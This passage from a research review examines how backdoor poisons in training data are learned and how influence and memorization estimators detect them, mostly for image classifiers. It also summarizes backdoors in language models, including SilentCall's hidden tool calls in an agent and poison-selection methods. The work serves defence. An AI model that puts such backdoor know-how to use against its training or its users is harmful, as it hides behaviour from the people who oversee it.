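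The table gives the results in per cent, alongside those of inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), a rival method based on the assumption that poisons do not improve accuracy on clean images. For the second setting, the detector used the 30% subsets.

| Attack and share of poisons | Success rate, no defence | AUROC of the detector's score | Success rate after the detector | Success rate after ISPL |
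|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 87.9 | 94.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2. Dirty-label, 5% | 96.4 | 92.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 50.5 | 74.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4. Dirty-label, 5% | 99.2 | 80.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 5. Clean-label, perturbed, 1.5% | 15.7 | 93.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 6. Clean-label, perturbed, 5% | 58.6 | 93.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 7. Clean-label, unperturbed, 5% | 26.1 | 91.1 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
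| 8. Clean-label, unperturbed, 10% | 50.6 | 95.5 | 3.4 | 26.1 |

ISPL did slightly better in the first six settings and clearly worse in the last two. Unperturbed clean-label poisons are ordinary pictures with correct labels and a small pattern, so they probably improve accuracy on clean images, contrary to ISPL's assumption. ISPL also lowered accuracy on clean test images less than the detector did, by at most 0.9 percentage points compared with 1.6 to 3.3. Part of that loss comes from the fixed removal rate. When 750 images are poisons, removing 5,000 discards at least 4,250 clean ones.

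Few defenders can train a model 100,000 times, which is one reason other detectors estimate influence from gradients. The success of this detector is relevant to what the network learns mainly because the detector finds poisons through their effects on one another, without using self-influence. These effects are directly visible in the datamodel weights, where poisons generally affected other poisons more than they affected clean images, and more than clean images affected one another. Either a shared rule or saturated poisons that can substitute for one another would produce this pattern.

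### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

In one demonstration, computer-generated hats were pasted onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, and the labels were left unchanged. The trained classifier then tended to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. In another, adding a tennis ball to a test picture was enough to make a classifier trained on the unmodified ImageNet dataset predict "tennis ball". In earlier work, deer antlers pushed a CIFAR-10 classifier towards "deer".

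The hats are the better example. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, and somebody who has only the dataset cannot know whether an attacker added it. The tennis ball shows that an attacker can sometimes control a classifier without poisoning it, but the example is less convincing as a backdoor. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls and the altered picture contains one, so the classifier's answer is at least partly right, unlike the answer "bird" for a truck with a red square.

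Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, provide evidence that rare natural features can act like triggers. They used a dataset of photographs sorted by object and context, such as autumn, grass or water. They removed every training image with one context, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. If the only autumn pictures show airplanes, for example, a network may classify a bear in autumn as an airplane. Putting back ten such pictures, under 0.02% of the training data, significantly increased this kind of error in five of nine trials.

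The argument is weaker for dirty-label poisons. Trucks labelled "bird" contradict thousands of other pictures of trucks, so a defender who assumes that most labels are correct can look for such contradictions. This shows that a mild assumption may be enough, which is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' claim that a defender must assume something. Manoj and Blum likewise prove that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training (training on inputs altered to raise the loss) can reveal that a training set contains a backdoor. They also show that, under similar assumptions, filtering out the poisons is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that is accurate and resists the backdoor.

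The measured strength of the trigger supports the rule account, because unrelated images with random wrong labels would be unlikely to raise one another's margins. Calling the trigger a feature is not enough, since under Khaddaj and colleagues' definition any list of unrelated images shares a feature, namely being on the list. They note that the definition should ideally be restricted to some class of valid features.

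### Removing half of the data

Lin and colleagues studied six poisoning setups, four of which were backdoor attacks. Two of these added a red square to CIFAR-10 images, one added a watermark to ImageNet images, and one added a neutral sentence to Amazon book reviews. The other two setups had no trigger. One gave a single wrong label to copies of one person's handwritten digits, and the other used Poison Frogs, a clean-label attack that makes imperceptible changes to training images. The data-removal results come from the two CIFAR-10 backdoors.

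In the larger of these, 50 of the 50,000 training images were poisons. Lin and colleagues trained networks on random subsets containing 1% to 99% of the data and recorded each network's confidence in the attacker's label for a triggered test image. The confidence varied with subset size only between about 10% and 50% of the data, where a subset contains roughly 5 to 25 poisons.

If 25 poisons are enough to make the model predict the attacker's label with near certainty, a poison with 49 others in the training set should have a memorization score close to zero, even though poisons make up only 0.1% of the data. But Lin and colleagues did not calculate this score, and their plot covers only one test image.

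They examined the effects of individual poisons in the smaller attack, which had 20 poisons among 49,970 images. First they used an influence function to estimate each training image's effect on the average loss over 20 triggered test images. Only 2 of the 20 poisons were among the 190 images with the highest estimates. A random ranking would put fewer than 0.1 poisons there on average, so the estimates contained a signal, but it was far too weak to find the attack.

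Influence functions are only approximations, so Lin and colleagues also retrained with single images left out. They trained 39 networks, each without one image. The omitted images were the ten with the highest influence estimates, the ten with the lowest, and the remaining poisons. Many poisons had leave-one-out effects almost as small as those of clean images, so even a better approximation of these effects would miss them. But they trained only one network per omitted image, so random differences between training runs may have hidden some small effects. The experiment also measured the loss on other triggered images, so it tests how well the attack works without one poison, and only indirectly whether the network memorized that poison.

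### Averaging over subset sizes

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to measure a sample's effect in training sets of several sizes, including some that are small enough for one more poison to matter. They call the result the *average marginal effect*:

$$\mathrm{AME}_i=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[U(S'\cup\{i\})-U(S')\big].$$

Here $q$ is an inclusion rate drawn from a list such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. $S'$ is a random subset that contains each sample other than $i$ with probability $q$, and $U(S')$ is the model's confidence in the attacker's label after training on $S'$. If $q$ is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average marginal effect is the Shapley value.

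Computing this separately for every sample would take too many training runs. Lin and colleagues instead train one collection of networks and estimate all the effects in a single regression, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. If only $k$ of the $N$ samples matter, they need a number of networks proportional to $k\log N$. To limit false alarms, they add dummy variables that cannot have influenced the output and select only samples whose estimated effects stand out from those of their dummies.

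In the 50-poison attack, Lin and colleagues found 54.4% of the poisons using about 12,500 networks, and 96.9% of the images they selected were poisons. In the 20-poison attack, they found 58.8% using about 2,500 networks, and 95.3% of the selected images were poisons. When they used only subsets of about half the data in the 50-poison attack, they found 3.2% of the poisons. They also used half as many networks in that test, but a drop this large fits their earlier finding that the output barely changes in subsets of that size.

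The most informative subset size also depended on the attack. Subsets of 20% worked well with 50 poisons but not with 20. With 20 poisons, subsets of 40% did better on average than subsets of 60%. The useful subsets therefore contained similar numbers of poisons, about ten in the larger attack and eight in the smaller one, although poisons made up 0.1% of the data in the larger attack and 0.04% in the smaller.

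Another experiment helps distinguish the two accounts. Lin and colleagues planted three attacks in the same dataset, each with 20 poisons and a trigger in a different place. For test images with one of the triggers, 96% to 98% of the training images that the method selected were poisons from the matching attack. If memorized pictures mainly affected pictures with similar content, many of the selected poisons would have come from the other two attacks. Instead, the poisons mainly influenced test images that had the same trigger, as the rule account predicts.

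### Very small numbers of poisons

Yang and colleagues added a pattern to 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or more training images of one class and kept the labels, as in a clean-label attack without perturbation. They trained five networks for each number of patterned images, on MNIST, Fashion (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They then counted the test images whose predicted probability for that class rose by more than 10 percentage points when they added the pattern.

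This count increased significantly between zero and three patterned images on all three datasets when the pattern was strong random noise across the whole picture. Small local patterns generally had weaker effects. A rise of 10 points often leaves the prediction unchanged, and accuracy on patterned test images began to fall further only at around 10 to 100 patterned training images. The pattern therefore affects the network with far fewer patterned training images than an attacker would need to rely on it.

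Yang and colleagues also tested how easily an outsider could tell from a network's outputs whether it had trained on a particular image. This was generally easier for patterned images when there were few of them. Each image thus seems to leave less of a trace as more images share its pattern, and its memorization score should also fall.

In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) put a letter "A", five pixels wide and high, in the corner of one training image, kept its label and retrained. When they did this to a highly typical image, the one with the lowest self-influence in MNIST as estimated by TracIn, its self-influence rose from $1.0\times10^{-13}$ to $7.5\times10^{4}$. The self-influence of the most unusual image, which already had the highest value, rose only from $6.6\times10^{4}$ to the same level.

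The comparison involves only two images, both correctly labeled. Their memorization scores could therefore be near zero despite their very high self-influence, so the two measures may disagree most for a lone clean-label poison.

A lone patterned image also had little effect on other images. Hartley and Tsaftaris repeated the test with 100 randomly chosen images from each of two datasets, adding the letter to one image at a time. Even in the five strongest cases on MNIST, the letter raised the average predicted probability of its class by only about 4 to 6 percentage points more than a random patch did. Some letters had no such effect, and the result varied with the random seed. In one network, however, a unit in the last hidden layer responded to the letter but not to random patches, so the network had learned something about the pattern itself from a single example.

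Other attacks need far more poisons. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language-model agent issue hidden tool calls. In 161 training runs on the model Qwen3-4B, the number of poisons ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean samples from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisons reached an attack success rate of 90%, and success became common at about 1,000 or more. Success showed no steady relation to the poisons' share of the data.

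Near this threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. In one configuration, four runs ended with training losses within 0.007 of one another but success rates between 23% and 99.7%. All four may have fitted the poisons about equally well, but some without learning a rule that worked on new inputs. The average success rate would then obscure the difference between runs in which the poisons are close to exceptions and runs in which they are instances of a rule. Nobody has tested this by measuring the memorization scores of the poisons in each run.

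### Direct memorization scores

No published study appears to calculate Feldman and Zhang's memorization score for backdoor poisons, at either high or very low doses. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses a similar method to report scores for samples that an attacker designed to score highly, with 100 networks per estimate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. One type of attack raised the scores, but it was meant to distort them, not to plant a backdoor.

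Dirty-label poisons with a shared trigger need not be memorized, because a network can learn each one's label from the other poisons. Some writers have nevertheless described poisons as memorized. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) argues that poisoning by changing labels must depend on memorization because networks memorize randomly labelled samples. This inference is sound for random label errors, which a network can't predict from the rest of the data, but it doesn't extend to poisons that share a trigger.

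*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) avoids this problem by defining memorization differently. It distinguishes memorizing a whole text from *element-wise memorization*, in which a language model links a part that many texts share, such as the trigger word "tf", to a particular output. This is a version of the rule account, although the paper calls it memorization. Repeating the word in different texts strengthens the link.

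The missing measurement would not require new training runs if the networks from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* still exist. In each setting, about half of the 100,000 networks trained on any given poison and the rest did not, as Feldman and Zhang's estimator requires. By their error bound, the typical error would be at most about 0.006. The result would apply to training sets with half of the poisons, which is still several hundred in every setting.

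Until then, $1-g(p-1)$ roughly approximates the memorization scores of dirty-label poisons. With the attack success rates in the table, it gives about 0.12, 0.04, 0.50 and 0.01 for the four dirty-label settings on the full training set. These estimates are probably too low for the three-part trigger, because the test images contain all three parts and each poison contains only one.

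## Self-influence estimated from gradients

Gradient estimates of self-influence need only one training run, and they are good at finding mislabelled images. Dirty-label poisons are also mislabelled, but most of them score low once the network has learned the trigger, because it then fits them easily and their gradients are small.

### Mislabelled images

Pruthi and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels. They then relabelled 10% of the training images, giving each one the incorrect class with the highest predicted probability, and trained again. When they ranked all the images by TracIn self-influence, the top 20% contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. With influence functions and representer points, another method that estimates influence from the last layer, the top 20% contained fewer than 50% of them. TracIn also did better than both on MNIST.

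Mislabelled images score high because their labels conflict with the rest of the data. If one truck is labelled "bird", training on thousands of correctly labelled trucks keeps moving the network towards predicting "truck". The loss on the mislabelled image therefore stays high for much of training, and its squared gradients add up to a high score. The loss on a correctly labelled truck falls early because training on the other trucks also reduces it.

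TracIn self-influence therefore measures how hard a sample is to fit, whether or not the network eventually fits it. The CIFAR-10 network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including most of the wrong ones. The MNIST network fitted only 89.94% of its training labels, 10% of which were wrong, so it probably fitted few of the wrong ones. A sample that the network never fits has a memorization score near zero, but its TracIn score can be among the highest in the dataset.

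### Backdoor poisons

*LAVA* (2023) judges the quality of training samples by comparing them with clean data. It also includes one of the few tests that rank backdoor poisons by self-influence. The test used CIFAR-10 with 2,500 poisons, each with a square trigger and the label "airplane". TracIn self-influence found far fewer of the poisons than a version of TracIn that measures each sample's effect on the loss for 10,000 clean images. LAVA's own score also did much better than self-influence, with at least 80% of the poisons in the first 20% of its ranking. With so many poisons, the attack may well have been in saturation, where each poison's self-influence should be low.

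*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) compares gradient lengths directly. In one of its attacks, a short burst of white noise makes a speech recognizer misclassify a spoken digit as the next digit up. Some clean recordings had larger gradients than any of the poisoned ones. TracIn self-influence is a sum of squared gradient lengths, so these clean recordings would probably score higher than all the poisons.

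A single patterned image can behave very differently. In Hartley and Tsaftaris's experiment, adding a letter to one typical MNIST image greatly increased its self-influence. The number of poisons matters partly because it affects how quickly the network learns them. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that the training loss on poisons falls faster when they make up more of the data, which leaves less time for large gradients to accumulate.

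### The low-loss effect

Hammoudeh and Lowd examined why estimators miss well-learned poisons, using a task they designed to be unrealistically easy. They added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, labeled "airplane", to 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane. The 150 images therefore had a large group effect.

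One experiment used 30 trained networks and, for each one, estimated every training image's influence on the prediction for a new image of a zero. The 150 training zeros should have ranked highest, but none of the four standard estimators consistently placed them in the top five. Influence functions put frogs first. The zeros also had far lower training losses than the clean images, often by several orders of magnitude.

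The chain rule explains the connection between low loss and low influence. For a network with a single output $a$, the gradient of the loss on sample $z$ is

$$\nabla_w \ell(w,z)=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\,\nabla_w a.$$

The factor $\nabla_w a$ describes how the parameters affect the output, while $\partial\ell/\partial a$ depends on how well the network fits the sample. With the usual loss for two classes, the size of $\partial\ell/\partial a$ is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the sample's label. This is 0.4 for a clean frog with $p=0.6$ and 0.001 for a poison with $p=0.999$. If $\nabla_w a$ has the same length for both, the frog's gradient is 400 times as long. Self-influence scales with the square of the gradient's length, so the frog scores 160,000 times as high.

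Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for single-output models with common losses, a lower loss always means a smaller $\partial\ell/\partial a$. With more than two classes, this usually holds. They call the resulting bias the *low-loss penalty*. It most affects estimators that use only the final parameters, because the poisons have very low losses by the end of training. TracIn also uses checkpoints from before the network had fitted the poisons, and it did better in their test.

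Their correction divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, this gives *gradient aggregated similarity* (GAS):

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\eta_i}{b}\,\frac{\nabla_w\ell(w_{t_i},z)^{\top}\,\nabla_w\ell(w_{t_i},z')}{\lVert\nabla_w\ell(w_{t_i},z)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_w\ell(w_{t_i},z')\rVert}.$$

Here $z$ is a training sample, $z'$ is a test input paired with the label the model gives it, $b$ is the number of samples in each training step, and the other symbols are as in the TracIn formula. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

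In the test with the 150 zeros, all the corrected estimators did better than the originals, improving AUPRC by up to 25 times, and their five highest-ranked images were consistently zeros. GAS did best. The zeros pushed the parameters in nearly the same direction as a new zero would, which is expected under a shared rule. But handwritten zeros look alike as whole images, while typical backdoor poisons share only a small trigger, so the test is also an easy one for the rule account.

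The correction works only for cross-influence. The angle between a gradient and itself is always zero, so every training sample has the same GAS self-influence score. TracIn self-influence measures only the size of the gradient. A defender who wants to find low-loss poisons this way therefore needs a second input, such as a triggered test image, to compare them with.

### Results on four attacks

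Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the correction on two backdoor attacks and two attacks that target a particular test input or phrase:

- the speech backdoor, with 30 poisons per digit and 3,000 clean recordings
- an image backdoor, with 150 poisons in a training set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and a trigger of one pixel, four pixels or faint noise
- a text attack, with 50 poisons added to 67,349 movie-review sentences
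- a clean-label image attack on a single test picture, with 50 poisons in a training set of 25,000 pictures

A variant called GAS-L rescales the gradient separately in each layer. In one network, the first and last layers held only 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half of the gradient's length. Without this rescaling, a similarity between two samples in the other layers can be hard to detect.

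GAS and GAS-L found the speech and text poisons almost perfectly and most of the poisons in the two image attacks. Rescaling also improved the estimators that use only the final parameters, in one case by a factor of more than 600. When Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the training images with the most estimated influence on an ordinary test image, using the rescaled rankings led to at least as many misclassifications of that image as using the original ones. The low-loss penalty therefore affects influence estimates in general, including those for clean data.

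### Finding the target of an attack

To use cross-influence in this way, a defender needs to know at least one input that the attack affects. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method for finding one, FIT, relies on the number of training samples with unusually strong influence on a prediction. A prediction controlled by an attacker depends strongly on a whole group of training samples, whereas an ordinary one depends strongly on very few and weakly on many.

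For each test input being checked, FIT computes the GAS score of every training sample, subtracts the median score, and divides by a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. It then ranks the test inputs by their $\kappa$-th highest result, where $\kappa$ is a small number such as 10. This value is high only if at least $\kappa$ training samples have unusually high influence on the test input. The top-ranked inputs are the likely targets.

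FIT next removes the training samples with the most unusual influence on a likely target and retrains the model. It repeats both steps until the model stops giving the attacker's output for that target. It needs no separate clean data. The table shows the results in per cent when the defender starts from one true target and uses GAS.

| Attack | Success rate before | Poisons removed | Clean samples removed | Change in test accuracy |
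|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8 | 98.4 | 0.07 | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 90.5 | 87.6 | 0.50 | −0.1 |
| Text attack | 97.9 | 99.6 | 0.02 | +0.2 |
| Clean-label image attack | 77.9 | 65.1 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

The procedure runs until the success rate on the chosen target reaches zero, so the effect on other triggered inputs is a better test. After FIT removed the poisons linked to one target, the overall success rate fell to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and 11.9% for the image backdoor. The samples that strongly influenced one triggered input were therefore also responsible for most of the attack on the others, which supports the rule account.

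Target identification was also nearly perfect for the speech, text and image-backdoor attacks. For the clean-label image attack, the true target ranked first about three times out of four.

An attacker who knows about GAS can design poisons that appear less influential. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's test of such an attack, the AUPRC for finding the poisons fell only from 73% to 68%, and for finding the target from 86% to 78%. However, the attacker could only approximate the scores, and a closer approximation might hide the poisons better. FIT can also fail if there are fewer than $\kappa$ poisons, or if they make up so much of the data (for example, 10%) that their influence no longer looks unusual.

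### How much scores vary between training runs

The results so far are mostly averages over many trials, and a defender with one trained network may get a very different ranking. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) measured this variation on two small datasets, one with 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 and the other with about 800 handwritten letters A and B from CoMNIST.

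The first experiment used pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each test image, it compared the two networks' influence scores across all the training samples. TracIn scores had a correlation of about 0.78 on MNIST and 0.79 on CoMNIST, while the correlations for influence functions were 0.02 and 0.00.

Leave-one-out retraining, which researchers often use as the standard for judging other estimators, was almost as unstable, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.01. On CoMNIST, the top tenth of the training samples in one run shared 11.6% of its members with the top tenth in another, barely more than the 10% expected by chance. Removing one sample usually changes the loss less than training randomness does.

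As a remedy, K and Søgaard averaged each score over 20 networks with different starting weights and data orders. To measure the benefit, they compared the averages from two separate sets of 20 networks. They then tested whether the averaged scores could find backdoor poisons. They added a trigger to 100 zeros in MNIST and labelled them 1, and did the same with the letter A in CoMNIST, labelling it B. An estimator passed if the poisons had, on average, more influence on triggered test images than clean samples did.

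| Estimator | Correlation on MNIST, single runs | Correlation on MNIST, averages | Correlation on CoMNIST, single runs | Correlation on CoMNIST, averages | Found the poisons on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | MNIST only |
| TracIn, every step | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.82 | both |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.94 | both |
| Representer points | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 | MNIST only |
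| Dot product of final gradients | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.87 | MNIST only |
| Cosine of final gradients | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | both |

Averaging made every estimator except influence functions more stable, but stable estimators did not always find the poisoned samples. Representer point scores agreed almost perfectly between the two sets of networks, yet they failed to identify the poisoned samples in CoMNIST.

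The low-loss effect may explain the last column. The dot product of the final gradients failed on CoMNIST, but the cosine, which removes the gradients' length, succeeded. TracIn succeeded without removing the length, perhaps because it includes gradients from before the network had fitted the poisons. K and Søgaard did not test this explanation, and their networks and datasets were very small. Their comparison of averages is also less informative than a ranking, because poisons can have more influence on average while many individual poisons rank below clean samples.

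They also question a common check on influence estimators, which requires each training sample to be the most influential sample for its own prediction. They argue that this check is justified only if the model memorizes all its training samples, because otherwise a different sample near the boundary between two classes may have more influence on the prediction. For a poison in a saturated backdoor, high self-influence would be an incorrect estimate.

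Training randomness also affects rankings of poisoned text. *f-INE* (2025), a method that accounts for this randomness, placed over 60% of the poisoned instructions about one topic in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for an earlier gradient method.

### Directions that many samples share

TracIn and influence functions would disagree even if training were not random, because they treat shared directions differently. The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions $v_j$ in parameter space, each with a curvature $h_j$ that measures how sharply the training loss bends along it. If $c_j$ is the component of a sample's gradient along $v_j$, the two kinds of self-influence at one checkpoint are

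$$\text{squared gradient}=\sum_j c_j^2,\qquad \text{influence function}=\sum_j \frac{c_j^2}{h_j+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping term and the squared gradient leaves out TracIn's step size. A direction that affects the predictions for many samples usually has high curvature, so the influence function gives it little weight. The squared gradient gives every direction the same weight.

In the earlier ridge-regression example with 500 poisons, a poison's squared gradient is 9 when the model's output is wrong by one unit, whether the poison shares its trigger with the other 499 or has a private pattern. But the influence-function form gives the same values as the leverage, 0.002 for the shared trigger and 0.90 for the private pattern.

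In a deep network, a poisoned sample can therefore have low self-influence for two reasons. Many other samples may share its gradient direction, as the rule account predicts, or its gradient may be small because the network already fits it. The second reason also applies to samples that the network has memorized separately, so a low score caused by a small gradient is little evidence of how the backdoor is stored. Dividing the influence-function score by the squared length of the gradient could distinguish the two cases, because the result depends only on the gradient's direction and on how many other samples share it.

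Self-influence scores also depend on which samples are used to compute the Hessian. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use only a small set of trusted clean samples. They argue that a hidden backdoor must rely mostly on directions in which the clean loss is flat, because changes in other directions would damage the model's ordinary predictions. The inverse Hessian gives these flat directions a large weight. In the ridge example, leaving the poisons out of the Hessian raises each poison's score from 0.002 to 9.

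Experiments by Keenan and colleagues are consistent with this. They made small random changes to a trained model's parameters and recorded the loss on different inputs. The loss tended to vary more for anomalous inputs, such as those with a trigger, than for clean ones. Under their approximation, the variance of an input's loss is its self-influence computed with the clean Hessian. But they measured test inputs rather than poisoned training samples, and they checked the claim about flat directions only in a toy model. They note that clean and backdoor gradients overlap to some extent in real networks.

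A poisoned sample can have high self-influence relative to the clean data but low relative to the full training set, so its score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the Hessian included the other poisoned samples.

Results also disagree between practical approximations. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranked CIFAR-10 training images by their estimated influence on a triggered test image. For a small patch trigger, the AUROC for detecting poisons was 87% with EK-FAC and 60% with TRAK, both of which approximate influence functions. Even with EK-FAC, only 2.8% of the images above the chosen cutoff were poisons.

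The influence of poisoned samples also depends on how flexible the classifier is. In *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), the training samples that most influenced a flexible classifier's prediction often contained the trigger. A heavily regularized classifier, which can fit fewer details, relied less on samples containing the trigger.

### Input-loss curvature

*Input-loss curvature*, the substitute for the memorization score that Ravikumar and colleagues studied, concerns changes to the input instead of the parameters. One way to estimate it is

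$$\mathrm{curv}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\frac{\lVert\nabla_x L(x+hv)-\nabla_x L(x)\rVert^2}{h^2}\right],$$

where $x$ is the image, $v$ is a random pattern of $+1$s and $-1$s, and $h$ is a small number. Each random pattern requires only two gradient calculations. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) proposed using this kind of curvature to measure memorization, and Ravikumar and colleagues later gave a theoretical explanation for the link.

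*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) applied a related measure to backdoors. It replaces the random pattern with the trigger $k$:

$$\gamma(x)=\lVert\nabla_x L(x+k)-\nabla_x L(x)\rVert.$$

The aim was to help an attacker choose which 500 CIFAR-10 images to poison. Images that an iterative search had selected as effective poisons tended to have lower $\gamma$ than randomly chosen ones. Poisoning the 500 images with the lowest $\gamma$ worked better than poisoning the 500 with the highest, but both did worse than a random choice, probably because images with similar values are too much alike. Picking 500 at random from the 5,000 lowest gave the best results.

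These experiments compare possible poisons only with one another, so they do not show whether poisons have higher or lower curvature than clean images. No study appears to have made that comparison for ordinary input-loss curvature, and the result is hard to predict. A dirty-label poison is very close to a clean image with a different label, which could make the loss around it curve sharply. But if the network reliably recognizes the trigger, small random changes to the other pixels should hardly affect the loss.

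*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that curvature can help show when an image generator starts to memorize its training data, but not how many copies of a particular sample the data contain. For that question, the paper measures how the loss on a sample changes when the sample is removed from training. If the same limit applies to classifiers, curvature could fail to reflect the presence of other samples with the same trigger, which is the main reason a poison's memorization score falls.

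## How fast poisons are learned, forgotten and unlearned

A poison can have low self-influence merely because the network fits it early, so it helps to compare when networks learn poisons and when they learn random label errors. Random errors have nothing in common, so a network has to fit them one at a time, usually late in training. If a backdoor is one shared rule, a network should learn its poisons sooner than random errors and forget them less often. The backdoor should also survive when researchers switch off the neurons that hold details of individual samples.

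### Learning speed

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tracked the training loss of poisoned and clean samples in CIFAR-10 classifiers under three attacks. BadNets uses a small patch as its trigger, Blended mixes a faint second image into the whole picture, and SIG, a clean-label attack, adds a faint signal to the whole picture. In most cases the loss fell much faster on the poisons than on clean samples, and faster still with more poisons or a stronger trigger. Wu and colleagues conclude that a network first learns the simple link from the trigger to the target class, and later the more complex links from objects to their classes.

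BadNets was sometimes an exception. The loss on its poisons could fall more slowly than the clean loss, even though the finished network had a high attack success rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that data augmentation, which randomly alters each picture during training, often spoils such a small patch. When augmentation cuts off the patch, the poison is a truck labelled "bird", and the network cannot fit it by learning a rule about the patch. If this explanation is right, the slow fall does not show that the network memorized each poison separately.

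How fast poisons are learned also depends on how many there are. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* proposed a defence that sets aside the samples with unusually low loss early in training. When Wu and colleagues ran it against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, none of the 500 samples it set aside were poisons at a 5% poisoning rate, but all 500 were at 10%.

Some backdoors work well although the loss on their poisons stays high. Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), compared three kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10:

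- With a white square that works on images of any class, the loss on the poisons was always lower than on clean samples.
- With a *source-specific* backdoor, which turns airplanes with the square into automobiles but leaves other classes alone, the loss on the poisons was often higher. To train such a backdoor, the attacker also adds images from other classes that have the square and their correct labels.
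- With Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger comes from an optimization procedure, the loss on the poisons was always higher. The attack nevertheless succeeded on 98% of triggered test images, with poisons making up only 0.05% of the data, or 25 images.

Slow learning is weak evidence for the exception account, because a rule can also be slow to learn. A source-specific backdoor can be a rule, for example, but it requires the network to combine the trigger with the object's class, which is harder than responding to the trigger alone. Fast learning is better evidence for the rule account, at least for dirty-label poisons, because a network is slow to fit wrong labels one by one.

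The same difference in speed appears in small language models. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-style models on number sequences or Wikipedia text and altered a small part of the training data in one of two ways. In "noise" sequences, they changed randomly chosen tokens (the units of text or numbers that the model reads) by one step up or down. In "backdoor" sequences, they replaced everything after a trigger with one repeated token. The models learned the backdoor sequences in fewer epochs (passes through the data) than the noise sequences. After training, a four-layer language model reproduced 100% of the backdoor sequences but only 13% of the noise sequences, while a four-layer model of number sequences reproduced 99.5% and 35%, respectively.

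Sakarvadia and colleagues count every reproduced sequence as memorized. But a model that had learned only to repeat a particular token after the trigger would also score 100% on the backdoor, without having stored a single sequence. A repeated token is also an extremely simple output, so some of the difference in speed between the backdoor and the noise may come from that simplicity rather than from how many sequences share the trigger.

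### Gradients that point the same way

If the poisons teach one rule, they should push the network's parameters in similar directions. Wu and colleagues measured this in the Blended attack with the *gradient signal-to-noise ratio*. For the $j$-th parameter it is

$$\mathrm{GSNR}_j=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_z[g_j(z)]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_z[g_j(z)]},$$

where $g_j(z)$ is the $j$-th component of the loss gradient on sample $z$, and the mean and variance are over a group of samples. The ratio is large when most samples in the group push the parameter the same way. Averaged over all parameters, it was much larger for poisons than for clean samples at every dose and trigger strength, especially early in training.

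Wu and colleagues attribute this to the labels, since all the poisons push the network towards one class, while the clean samples push it towards ten. The trigger may add to the agreement, but the measurement cannot separate the two causes. A better control would be a group of images that all have the same wrong label and no trigger.

They also found much larger gradient norms for the poisons, which seems to contradict the finding that well-learned poisons have small gradients. But the quantity appears to be the length of the group's average gradient, and that depends on agreement as well as size. If $n$ gradients all have length $r$ and the average cosine between two of them is $c$, their average has length

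$$\lVert\bar g\rVert=r\sqrt{\frac1n+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)c}.$$

Suppose 500 poisons have gradients of length 1 with an average cosine of 0.5, and 49,500 clean samples have gradients of length 3 with an average cosine of 0.01. The average gradient then has a length of about 0.71 for the poisons and 0.30 for the clean samples. But each clean sample has a squared gradient length of 9, compared with 1 for each poison, so a self-influence ranking at that checkpoint would put every clean sample above every poison. The poisons' average gradient is larger because their gradients point in similar directions, even though each one is small.

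### Forgetting

A *forgetting event* occurs when a network predicts a training sample's assigned label after one epoch but a different label after the next. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with the Blended attack, networks forgot poisons less often as the number of poisons and the strength of the trigger increased. They forgot poisons less often than clean samples only when both were high enough. The common claim that networks seldom forget poisons therefore holds for strong attacks but can be false for weak ones.

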